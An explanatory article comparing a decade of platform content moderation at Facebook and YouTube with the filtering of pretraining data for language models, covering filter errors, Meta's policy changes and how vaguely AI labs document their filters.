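# What a decade of platform moderation teaches about filtering AI training data

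## How is filtering training data like moderating a platform?

Content moderation is how a platform such as Facebook or YouTube decides which user posts to remove, restrict or keep. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make similar decisions about other people's writing before *pretraining*. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge, mostly web-based collection. A *pretraining filter* is any rule or program used to exclude text from that collection.

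Filtering training data and moderating a platform share some tools. Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, began as an aid for people who moderate online comments, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) lists it among the programs that developers now apply to training data. Platform moderation also came first, and researchers, journalists and angry users have spent more than a decade documenting its mistakes, many of which involve removing harmless speech. If filtering is similar enough to moderation, developers could use that record to anticipate some of their own mistakes.

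### One text, two routes

Suppose a woman writes about a stranger who shouted a slur at her on a bus, and she quotes the slur. She posts the text on Facebook and on her blog.

On Facebook, her post falls under the Community Standards, the written rules of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Users there post billions of items a day, so a program makes the first check. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how platforms usually build such a program. Staff write guidelines, human annotators use them to label a large set of examples, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the classifier's task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The platform then picks a *threshold*, the score above which it removes a post. Another user can also report the post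 for review, though Meta lets software settle those reports too where it can.

People review the cases that the software cannot settle. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has a queue of posts, which are routed by language and subject and can be escalated to specialists. Meta sometimes gives reviewers extra context, such as that a word historically used as a slur can be hateful when one person uses it and self-empowering when another does. That context might keep the woman's post up. If the post is removed, the platform normally tells her, and she can appeal.

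People's role in this route shrank in 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review and would do more by the end of the year. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated that March, Meta promises that people will still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, but it makes no such explicit promise about single posts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian the new systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while results in a smaller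 language get worse.

No reviewer looks at the copy on her blog. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which most open training datasets start, downloads it along with billions of other pages. Developers then process the pages in different ways, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account. Its developers began with 252.6 billion documents. They dropped pages whose web addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages that a language identifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, left 9.7 billion. The developers then scored the rest with a quality classifier, discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. The final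 mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original number.

Most of those removals have nothing to do with harm. Deduplication is nearly universal, and a duplicate page may be harmless. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its pipeline with four well-known ones, and all five remove duplicates. The share of pages that a developer discards is therefore a poor comparison for the number of posts that a platform takes down.

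Developers differ a good deal in the steps they take against harmful text, so one laboratory might keep the woman's page and another might remove it. *Olmo 3* lists no toxicity classifier (a program trained on human labels to score how hateful, abusive or obscene a text is) among its steps for web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adds a classifier for "sensitive content" to the usual address, language and quality filters, and includes safety among the scores used to choose pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a cruder method in C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from one Common Crawl snapshot. They removed every page containing any word on a list of obscenities and slurs. *FLUX* (2026) used a bad-words filter in two intermediate versions of its pipeline but left it out of the final one.

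### The families of filters

Most toxicity filtering uses web addresses, word lists or classifier scores, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). An address blocklist removes pages based on their address, regardless of their text. The UT1 list, which the developers of a German model used in *From Data to Device* (2026), covers categories such as adult sites, malware, phishing and fake news. A word list checks the text, but only for single words. In a set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all referring to a female dog or another animal. Classifiers score whole passages, which helps, but they make other errors. One that Arnett and colleagues tried on old scanned documents gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". It had been trained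 on modern web text, which is very different from those documents.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and grouped the filtering methods into eight families. Besides the ones above, they count *quality filters*, which keep text resembling a reference the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. Some developers select text instead of removing it, taking only authoritative sources or only pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Others use human evaluators. In the last family, developers say they filter according to their own safety policy.

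In an experiment accompanying the survey, the two researchers took samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, found the sentences that mention identifiable people, and ran seven filters over them. They set the threshold at 0.8 for Perspective and for profanity-check, an open-source program. Each range below spans the results for four groups of people, divided by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin.

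| Filter | Kind | Share of mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | word list | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Hatebase terms | word list | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Perspective | toxicity classifier | 0.11% to 0.13% |
| fastText classifier | toxicity classifier | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| profanity-check | toxicity classifier | 0.21% to 0.89% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | quality filter | 11.2% to 17.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | quality filter | 33.1% to 44.6% |

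The quality filters cut far more than anything designed to catch abuse, but they mostly don't catch the abuse. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Discarding the same share of sentences at random would have removed slightly more of the flagged ones.

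### Counting the mistakes

A removal filter can mistakenly remove harmless text, a *false positive*, or keep harmful text, a *false negative*. *Recall* is the share of harmful text that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of removed text that is harmful. When harmful text is rare, a filter with high recall usually does not have high precision.

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 pages are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful pages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

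| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmful pages | 9,000 | 1,000 (false negatives) |
| 990,000 harmless pages | 49,500 (false positives) | 940,500 |

The filter's recall is 90%, and its precision is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%. A developer may still be happy with it, since it cuts the harmful share of the data from 1% to about 0.1% while removing one harmless page in twenty. For the people who wrote the removed pages, though, the filter was usually wrong, because more than five in six of those pages were harmless.

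Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the developer raises it until the filter catches only 60% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The filter now removes 6,000 harmful pages and 4,950 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 55%, but 4,000 harmful pages remain in the training data.

Precision also depends on what share of the filter's input breaks a rule, and a platform can raise that share by filtering posts that users have reported. If the original filter ran on a million reported posts, 30% of which broke a rule, it would remove 270,000 posts correctly and 35,000 wrongly, a precision of about 89%. A web crawl comes with no such reports, so a pretraining filter has to work on everything.

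Meta's *How technology detects violations*, last updated in 2023, reports that in most categories, of the content Meta acted on, its technology found more than 90% before anyone reported it. This figure doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out harmful posts that nobody found, or precision, because it counts wrongly removed posts the same as any others.

Pipelines run filters in sequence, so small gaps between groups grow, even when no single filter looks very unfair. If each of three filters keeps 90% of one group's harmless pages and 80% of another's, together they keep 73% of the first group's pages (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 51% of the second's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Two groups that began with equal amounts of text end with a split of about 59 to 41.

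The multiplication assumes that each filter's mistakes are independent of the others'. If all three flagged the same pages, the later two would remove nothing new, and the survival rates would stay at 90% and 80%. Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts show both high and low overlap. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged, so a developer who adds Perspective to profanity-check loses little extra text. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so adding that classifier removes some 1,700 sentences that profanity-check alone would have kept. A developer would therefore have to measure how much the mistakes compound for each combination of filters.

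### Where the likeness stops

When Facebook removes the woman's post, it normally tells her. A developer who drops her blog page from its training data doesn't, so she can hardly appeal. But her page stays online, and she loses no readers.

A platform moderator can also have more evidence for each decision than a pretraining filter. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* gives the moderating model the user's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A pretraining filter usually has only a page and its address, which makes it hard to tell a person who quotes a slur from a person who means it.

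Mistakes have different effects in moderation and filtering. Wrongly removing a post harms its author immediately, whereas losing one web page hardly affects a model, since that page would be one of about 3 billion in the *Olmo 3* mix. Removing a whole kind of text may matter a great deal. Dodge and colleagues argue that models will perform poorly on writing from and about minorities if filters remove it, although they measured the removals and did not train models to check the effect.

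Facebook can also restore a post in moments, but restoring text that was filtered out of a model's training data can mean training the model again. After training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers found that a filtering bug had left some test questions in the training data. They judged retraining too expensive and estimated the effect of the error instead, as Dodge and colleagues recount. Pretraining Olmo 3's larger model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 high-end chips. Platforms have a milder version of this problem. *Policy-as-Prompt* points out that relabelling old training examples is often impractical when guidelines change.

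A more general objection to the comparison is that a pretraining filter resembles only the most mechanical part of moderation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation takes deliberation, appeals and a reading of a community's values, and that an automated classifier supplies none of these by itself. The objection seems right for most pipelines, and it limits which lessons should carry over. The errors of word lists and classifiers could well recur. Mishandled appeals cannot recur where there is no appeals process, though the lack of one may also do harm.

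A lesson from moderation is best treated as a testable claim that a particular failure researchers have documented on platforms also occurs in filtered training data. One such claim is that filters remove harmless text in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, more often than other harmless text. A researcher who counts the removals may find a wide gap, no gap, or a gap in a filter that removes so little text that the dataset barely changes. At the threshold Stranisci and Hardmeier chose, Perspective removed little more than one mention in a thousand for any of their four groups.

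## How did platforms' rules become detailed and public?

Platforms once gave their reviewers and annotators very short guidelines. In 2008, Facebook's were about a page long. Charlotte Willner, who moderated posts there, recalled that most of her training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". Her husband Dave, who joined the moderation team soon afterwards, remembered a list of things to delete, "like Hitler and naked people", with no reasons stated.

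For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed the Willners and others who wrote early policies at Facebook and YouTube. She describes their work as a change from *standards* to *rules*. A standard states a purpose and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it, as in "don't drive too fast". A rule specifies something observable, such as a limit of 65 miles per hour. Under the standard, a police officer can allow for fog or an empty road, but two officers may treat the same driver differently. Under the rule, they will nearly always agree that a driver doing 70 broke it, even if the driver was on the way to a hospital.

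### From one page to eighty

In mid-2006, sixty people at YouTube reviewed every video that users flagged. Ten of them handled violations of the terms of service, using one page of bullet points on topics such as animal abuse, blood and nudity. That autumn, the team worked with lawyers and policy executives to expand the page into a six-page booklet. Uploads grew from 20 hours of video a minute in May 2009 to 48 hours in May 2011. YouTube enlarged the team, outsourced the work and gave reviewers a booklet of precise rules, which it kept annotating and reissuing.

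Many of the new rules were exceptions to old ones. Nicole Wong, who helped write them, told Klonick about an untitled video from 2007 that showed a brutal attack on an Egyptian protester. She had taken it down, realised it mattered as a human rights document and put it back up. She and her colleagues then had to add another exception to the ban on violence.

Dave Willner's early drafts of Facebook's rules included instructions such as "Take down things that are mean, or racist, or bullying". He dropped these because forty college students told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. In 2009 he wrote roughly 15,000 words of rules about things a reviewer could observe, so that any two reviewers would reach the same decision on the same post. He called this a form of technical writing. Reviewers can reliably delete photos of orange hats, for example, but not photos of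 ugly clothes. By the time Klonick published her article, the document ran to more than eighty pages.

Klonick attributes the change to the growing volume of posts, the spread of users around the world, and the more varied backgrounds of the reviewers. A standard works best among people who already agree on what its words mean. Facebook's first moderators in Palo Alto closely resembled the American students whose posts they judged, so their gut feelings probably matched their users' fairly well. In January 2009 the company opened an office in Dublin and began to outsource moderation, and it later set up a team in Hyderabad. A reviewer there can apply a rule about orange hats without sharing a Californian student's taste in clothes. Volume alone may have been enough to start the process, though, since YouTube wrote its six-page booklet while its team was still small.

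### Mistakes built into the rules

A rule only approximates its purpose. It covers some harmless posts and misses some harmful ones, so a reviewer who follows it perfectly still produces false positives and false negatives.

At Facebook, for example, global policy manager Jud Hoffman and his team devised a test for threats with four elements: time, place, method and target. If a post specified any three, reviewers removed it. In May 2017 The Guardian revealed the contents of more than 100 internal training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, in a story The Irish Times also ran as *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*. The documents similarly treat violent language as mostly an expression of frustration until it becomes specific. Reviewers could leave up advice on how "to snap a bitch's neck", which specifies a method but no particular target, time or place. They had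 to delete "Someone shoot Trump", even though it specifies only a method and a target, because heads of state belonged to a protected category.

The reasoning is partly sensible, since people write "I'm going to kill you" far more often than they mean it. But it also let reviewers leave up "I hope someone kills you", which can frighten the person who receives it even if it isn't a credible plan.

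Bullying was even harder, because the usual definition depends on a difference in power and a history between two people, and reviewers could see neither. Facebook settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and unwelcome. Hoffman told Klonick he was sure people exploited this rule, and that he still didn't know whether it was the right decision.

Some of the rules look arbitrary because they relied on features that reviewers could see but that had little to do with the rules' purpose. The leaked documents allowed handmade art that showed sexual activity but not digital art that did. Anyone with more than 100,000 followers counted as a public figure and lost some of the protection that private people had. Moderators complained about such arbitrary rules and about often having "just 10 seconds" for a decision, though even a slower, more careful reviewer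 would have had to apply the same rules.

### One policy over two decades

The wording of Facebook's hate speech policy has grown over time. The policy now relies on a list of *protected characteristics*, traits such as race or religion for which users may not attack people. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* traces the policy from Facebook's launch to 2023 and counts the characteristics in each year.

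| Year | Wording or main addition | Protected characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No hate speech clause; Facebook may delete whatever "might be offensive" | 0 |
| 2005 | Ban on content that is "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable" | 2 |
| 2009 | Ban on "content that is hateful" | 0 |
| 2011 | Ban on "singling out" people for their characteristics | 9 |
| 2012 | Ban on "attacks" | 9 |
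| 2018 | Attack defined as "violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority, and calls for exclusion or segregation" | 12 |
| 2020 | Harmful stereotypes and Holocaust denial added | 14 |

Two of the fourteen characteristics, age and occupation, count only in combination with another. Some later changes narrowed the policy. In June 2021 Facebook specified that it protected people rather than concepts or institutions, and in November it added an exception for satire after a decision by its Oversight Board.

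The Future of Free Speech concludes that the policy became considerably broader after 2012, but the bans themselves widened less than the text did. Most of the new categories, including slurs, cursing and dehumanisation, first appear in 2018, when Facebook published its internal guidelines. Hoffman's team had been working on a rule for racial slurs years earlier, and the vague wording of 2005 could have covered almost anything a reviewer disliked. The growing list of protected characteristics and the ban on Holocaust denial, which reversed the position of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, are better evidence that the bans widened.

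The sentence "I hate men" shows how more detailed rules changed moderation. In 2008 a moderator would have judged it by gut feeling, and in 2012 by whether they considered it an attack. Later rules are easier to check because Meta's current policy page, *Hateful conduct*, includes its earlier versions. From 2018 Facebook listed "I hate" and even "I don't like" as banned expressions of contempt when their target was a protected group. Sex is a protected characteristic, so "I hate men" broke the rule. This broad rule also caught speech that few people would call hateful. Facebook made an exception for one common case, contempt towards a gender in the context of a break-up, provided the user made the intention clear.

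### Publication and the change log

Until 2018, Facebook's users could read its Community Standards but not the instructions its reviewers followed. In June 2017, a month after the Guardian's story, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) explained in general terms how the company defined and removed hate speech. Facebook published the reviewers' instructions in April 2018.

Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) that the company published its guidelines so that people would understand where it drew the line and outside experts could suggest improvements. She said that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal ones, and that the rules themselves were not new. *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* describes nearly 8,000 words of rules on more than twenty offences. One rule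 covered videos of someone "tossing, rotating, or shaking" an infant too young to stand, and listed the body parts the person might be holding the child by.

The published text was still about half as long as Willner's first draft from 2009. Bickert's "closely mirror" therefore seems to overstate how well it matched the company's instructions, unless the company had shortened them a lot, and Klonick's figure of eighty pages suggests that it hadn't. The Independent reported in January 2025 that the public document only summarises moderators' rules, which are far more detailed and usually secret.

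Meta's policy page omits some details of its rules, such as how it treats the word "Zionist." The page doesn't mention the word and has only a general sentence about words that can act as proxies for a protected characteristic. PhoneArena's *Meta revises hate speech rules* reports that Meta explained the rule in a separate announcement. It would remove attacks on "Zionists" that use antisemitic stereotypes or threaten Jews or Israelis, but not attacks that are explicitly about the political movement.

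Bickert also promised a searchable archive of changes. By February 2024 Meta listed 25 dated versions of its hate speech policy, starting in May 2018. Eight date from 2020 and one from 2023. Comparisons between versions mark the words Meta added and deleted, so an outsider can check what changed without relying on the company's summary.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

The most prominent change in the log came on 7 January 2025, when Meta loosened the policy and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". Meta said it did this because moderation made too many mistakes. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented the wider changes as a return to the company's "roots around free expression" and said governments and established media had pushed for more censorship for years.

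The policy divides attacks into two tiers, with the more severe ones in Tier 1. A comparison of the old and new wording gives these results:

| Statement | Policy of February 2024 | Policy after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Women are household objects | Tier 1 ban | No longer listed |
| An ethnic group is "filth" | Tier 1 ban | Tier 2 ban on allegations of "dirtiness" |
| Migrants are "filth" | Tier 1 ban | No ban listed, since Tier 2 omits immigration status |
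| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Tier 2 ban | Explicitly allowed |
| Women should not serve in the military | Tier 2 ban on economic exclusion | Explicitly allowed |
| Black people are farm equipment | Tier 1 ban | Tier 1 ban, now under harmful stereotypes |

Deletions in the log are easy to misread. Meta deleted "filth" from Tier 1 but put "dirtiness" among the insults in Tier 2, which still protects ethnic groups. Migrants as such lost protection from this insult, because they are protected only from Tier 1 attacks. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) incorrectly reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth". Meta also dropped the sentence that hate speech may promote offline violence but kept a reference to such violence in its definition of harmful stereotypes. Schneide's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025) incorrectly reported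 that Meta had removed every mention of offline violence.

Meta's rewrite left it unclear whether "I hate men" is allowed. Meta deleted the list that contained "I hate" and kept only expressions suggesting that the target causes sickness, such as "make me vomit". But in the policy's introduction, Meta still promises to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust". "I hate men" would probably stay up, but a reviewer would need the internal guidance to be sure.

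The free-speech organisation FIRE welcomed the simpler policies in Meta's rewrite and the fewer opportunities for automatic systems to flag harmless posts. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised Meta for loosening restrictions on important social speech. EFF, a digital rights group, saw the rewrite as an attempt to appease the incoming Trump administration. Meta had argued that its users should be free to say what people can say on television or in Congress, and EFF objected that the company applied this principle selectively, above all to speech against LGBTQ people. A critic quoted in Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules as Zuckerberg Cites 'Recent Elections'* added a financial motive, since the change would reduce business costs.

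The wording offers some support for each side. A ban on "I don't like" was bound to catch harmless posts, and deleting it should reduce false positives. The new allowance for allegations of mental illness is harder to explain as error reduction. Meta still bans such allegations in general but now exempts those based on gender or sexual orientation, so reviewers have one more distinction to apply. Here Meta changed its view of what users should be free to say, so removing these posts, which was correct under the old rules, would now be a mistake.

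### Language models as reviewers

Platforms wrote rules about observable features because large numbers of people had to apply them consistently. That reason weakens if language models do most of the reviewing, as Meta plans. The models' planned share of reviewing exceeds 90% for some formats, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta first used Google's Gemini for reviewing, then switched to its own model trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026).

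A language model can follow a policy written into its prompt, so a platform can change the policy by editing the prompt instead of relabelling old examples, which *Policy-as-Prompt* calls impractical. A single model told to delete all racist speech might also be more consistent than Willner's forty students, which would make standards usable again. But it could be consistently wrong, and its idea of racism would come from its training, where users can't look it up.

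Meta's model probably still reflects the old rulebook, because it learned from the decisions of moderators who were applying those detailed rules. It may have learned their mistakes too. If Meta wants to retrain the model after a policy change, it will need new human decisions, and fewer people are left to make them. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes The Guardian's report that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

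*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. Meta introduced its more advanced systems in March, so the timing fits the employees' complaints about them. But a monitor's count also rises when more people know where to report a takedown, and it's impossible to tell from these figures how much each cause contributed.

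The staff cuts at X, formerly Twitter, came earlier. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it dismantled much of its safety operation and reinstated accounts it had suspended for breaking its rules. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common on the platform, and those for transgender people 62% more common. X sued the group in 2023, and a court dismissed the case the following year. Musk also called moderation censorship, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the staff cuts and how much from the change in attitude.

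### Consistency and its price

Detailed rules almost certainly made reviewers agree with one another more often than "Feel bad? Take it down" did, but it is unclear how much more often. Bickert said that mistakes came more often from fallible people than from unclear policies, and she described training, regular tests and weekly audits of reviewers' accuracy. These audits measure agreement with the rule, so a reviewer who correctly applies a bad rule passes. Her announcement gave no results from the tests or audits.

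Critics object that such rules make value judgements look technical. Facebook's rules, for example, sounded neutral because they protected every race and both sexes in the same way. According to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018), this meant that white men were a protected group under the leaked guidelines, while some threats of violence against women and ethnic groups could stay up because they weren't specific enough. Treating all races alike regardless of their history is defensible, but it is a moral position, and the reviewers who applied it had no say in it.

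In December 2020 The Washington Post reported that Facebook had begun changing its detection software to give priority to hate speech against Black people over comments about white people, men and Americans. The software had regularly removed slurs against white people while flagging innocuous posts by people of colour. Facebook did not change its list of protected characteristics. The Future of Free Speech, which recounts the episode, objects that a group can be a minority in one country and a majority in another.

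Political pressure has also pushed the rules in both directions. Zuckerberg complained of pressure to remove more, and his critics accused him of yielding to pressure to remove less. A vague standard wouldn't have protected Facebook from either, since a manager could have changed what moderators "feel bad" about with a few words in a meeting, and nobody outside would have known. Because the rules were published, outsiders could see the 2025 changes within a day, down to individual words, while the 2020 change became public only because a newspaper obtained internal documents. If Meta now changes its policy by retraining the model that reviews posts, that may not appear in the log either.

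## What do labs write down about the text they remove?

In its hate speech policy, Meta defines the attacks it bans, gives examples, lists exceptions and logs its changes. Most AI developers describe the text they remove from pretraining in a sentence or two.

One way to compare these descriptions is to apply them to an example page. Suppose a sexual health clinic has a web page about how chlamydia spreads and how to put on a condom. Hardly anybody would call it pornography, but a crude filter could easily remove it because it names body parts and uses the word "sex" a dozen times. If a developer has written its rules down well, a reader should be able to predict whether the page stays in the training data.

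### Fifty-five technical reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 documents covering models from early ones such as Google's BERT to the large chatbots of 2024. They took the reports of high-ranking models from six public leaderboards, added some of the papers those reports cite, and searched the text for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate".

The two researchers left ten models out of their eight families of filters because they found no filtering for harm described in the reports. The ten are Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova and Reka.

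That list probably overstates how little labs disclose. Alpaca and Zephyr are other developers' models with some extra training, so their makers had no pretraining data to filter. The GPT-4 entry looks like a mistake, since OpenAI's 2023 system card describes using classifiers and a word list to reduce the amount of erotic text in the training data. The list is also out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI both mention filtering, though only briefly, in documents from 2026.

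Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe how filtering and its documentation have changed over time. BERT's developers trained it on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with no filter for harm. Later developers filtered their data and disclosed how they did it. The Google researchers behind C4 released the dataset both with and without the filtering, so anyone could compare the two. More recent developers mostly withhold their scripts and results and describe their filters in very general terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute the period of openness to a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues. C4 came out before that critique, so it can't be the whole explanation, but it is clear from the documents that later descriptions became vaguer.

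The drift happened despite two templates that were supposed to prevent it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short standard form with headings for a model's intended uses, test results and training data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, a longer questionnaire about who made a dataset and why, how they cleaned it, whether they kept the raw version, and who will maintain it. A developer who answered all of the datasheet's questions would have much of the material for a rulebook.

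The large labs now publish model cards, or longer versions called system cards. These describe the finished model, with a heading or two for training data that a single sentence can fill. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the templates led to a first wave of full self-assessments, but later developers filled them in with generic descriptions.

### From a word list to a phrase

C4's word-list filter is the easiest to predict because its list, the List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words, is public. The list includes "sex", so the filter removes the clinic's page. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the list over their own samples, "sex" was among the five most frequent matches. The rule is bad, but anyone can see that by reading the list.

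EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave reasons for leaving whole sources out of The Pile, a dataset it released in 2020. It excluded the US Congressional Record, for example, because two centuries of political speech included a lot of extremely racist material. Readers can learn something about the group's values from reasons like this, but the reasons don't decide the case of the clinic.

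Meta's researchers defended the opposite choice in their 2023 paper on Llama 2. They did no further filtering for toxicity because they wanted the model to be more useful for tasks such as recognising hate speech, and because over-scrubbing can accidentally erase demographic groups from the data. Under this approach, no toxicity filter would have removed the clinic's page. The explanation is only a few lines long, but critics can test both reasons by checking whether filtered models are worse at recognising hate speech and whether filters remove some groups more than others.

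The Allen Institute for AI published the code, including the toxicity classifier, for Dolma, a 2024 dataset used to train the earlier Olmo models. A reader can run the clinic's page through the classifier, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did with their own samples, instead of guessing the result from a description. They also single out Dolma's developers as among the few who had checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

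Google's reports from the same years give much less detail. The 2023 Gemini report mentions safety filtering to remove harmful content "based on our policies". The 2024 report on Gemma, Google's family of smaller open models, adds that the filtering includes "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". This phrase fits almost any filter. It covers both C4's word list, which is a heuristic, and Dolma's classifier, which is a model, although the two might well treat the clinic's page differently.

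### The newest cards

Anthropic writes in *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for a model released in 2026, that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean sorting pages by language, subject, quality or harm, so the sentence would be true whether Anthropic filtered sexual text strictly or not at all.

OpenAI is slightly more specific. Its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which European law requires, lists quality filtering, deduplication and "safety filtering". An earlier leaflet, *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025), gives something closer to a rule, which is that the company excludes sites that mainly collect personal data and websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. A clinic's site presumably isn't known for any of these, so the page should pass that step.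 But a reader can't tell whether it would pass "safety filtering", which could cover anything from a blocklist of terrorist forums to C4's word list.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing hazardous biology from training data, makes a similar complaint about the industry, citing the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). It says some developers report filtering for safety, but none describe their methods, how much data they remove, or how much the filtering changed the model's abilities.

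Google's model cards have a heading for "Training Data Processing". Under it, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions deduplication and safety filtering in line with Google's "commitment to advancing AI safely". That phrase is too vague for anyone to use in deciding which of two pages to remove. Later cards often refer readers elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This is reasonable where Google built the newer model on the older one, but it means that a new card can come out without any new information about filtering.

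Gemma 4 is a recent successor to the model that Stranisci and Hardmeier used as their example of vagueness. According to the model card NVIDIA hosts for it, the data was "filtered for CSAM, sensitive data, quality, and safety". Of these terms, only CSAM (child sexual abuse material) has a reasonably clear legal meaning, and "safety" is still open to interpretation.

The developers of fully open models still write much more about their filtering. Readers of the Olmo 3 report, for example, can work out that no toxicity classifier would affect the clinic's page, though a blocklist of adult sites might if it wrongly included the clinic's address. The page could also fail one of the quality filters, but nobody can predict that without running them.

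### Precise about blank pages

The contrast between quality and harm is sharpest in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report explains at length how the developers chose the training data for Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026. They started with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion.

They then tested the quality rules that other developers commonly apply near the start of filtering. Those rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the text on the technical pages that Reflection AI eventually selected. Because of these false positives, the developers divided the pages by subject and looked for separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English.

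To choose between rules, they had a language model score a sample of pages for quality and calculated each rule's efficiency:

*efficiency = (average quality of the kept text − average quality before filtering) ÷ share of text removed*

A rule is efficient if it raises the average a lot while removing little text, so deleting text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Before adopting a rule, the developers also looked at the documents it would remove and those it would keep.

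The same calculation would work for harm, using the fall in the harmful share of the data instead of the rise in quality. In the earlier example of a million pages, 1% of them harmful, the filter with the low threshold removed 5.85% of all pages and cut the harmful share by about 0.89 percentage points, an efficiency of 0.15. With the higher threshold, it removed 1.1% of pages and cut the harmful share by about 0.6 points, an efficiency of 0.54. The second version leaves four times as many harmful pages in the data, but it reduces the harmful share far more per page removed. A developer might reasonably choose either, and outsiders would need only two numbers to see the choice.

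Reflection AI's paragraph on safety filtering has no such numbers. The company says it filtered "not safe for work" (NSFW) content and removed sensitive personal information, and that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. It doesn't define NSFW in that paragraph or give a threshold, an example or an error rate.

Elsewhere in the report, Reflection AI describes a detector for blank pages in scanned documents. Its precision is 98.2%, its recall is 96.5%, and it wrongly flags 0.06% of good pages. The company does not report how often it mistakes a clinic's page for pornography.

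When Reflection AI's developers tested their quality classifier, they included hand-picked pages meant to expose particular failures. Their example of such a page is a well-written document on a taboo subject. This is an encouraging sign that they had thought about pages like the clinic's. It is unclear whether the NSFW filter had a similar test.

| Document | Most specific wording on harmful text | The clinic's page |
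|---|---|---|
| C4 (2020) | Public word list, one match is enough | Removed |
| Llama 2 (2023) | No further toxicity filtering | Kept |
| Gemini (2023) | "based on our policies" | Unpredictable |
| Dolma (2024) | Public code and classifier | Anyone can run the classifier |
| Gemma (2024) | Heuristics and classifiers | Unpredictable |
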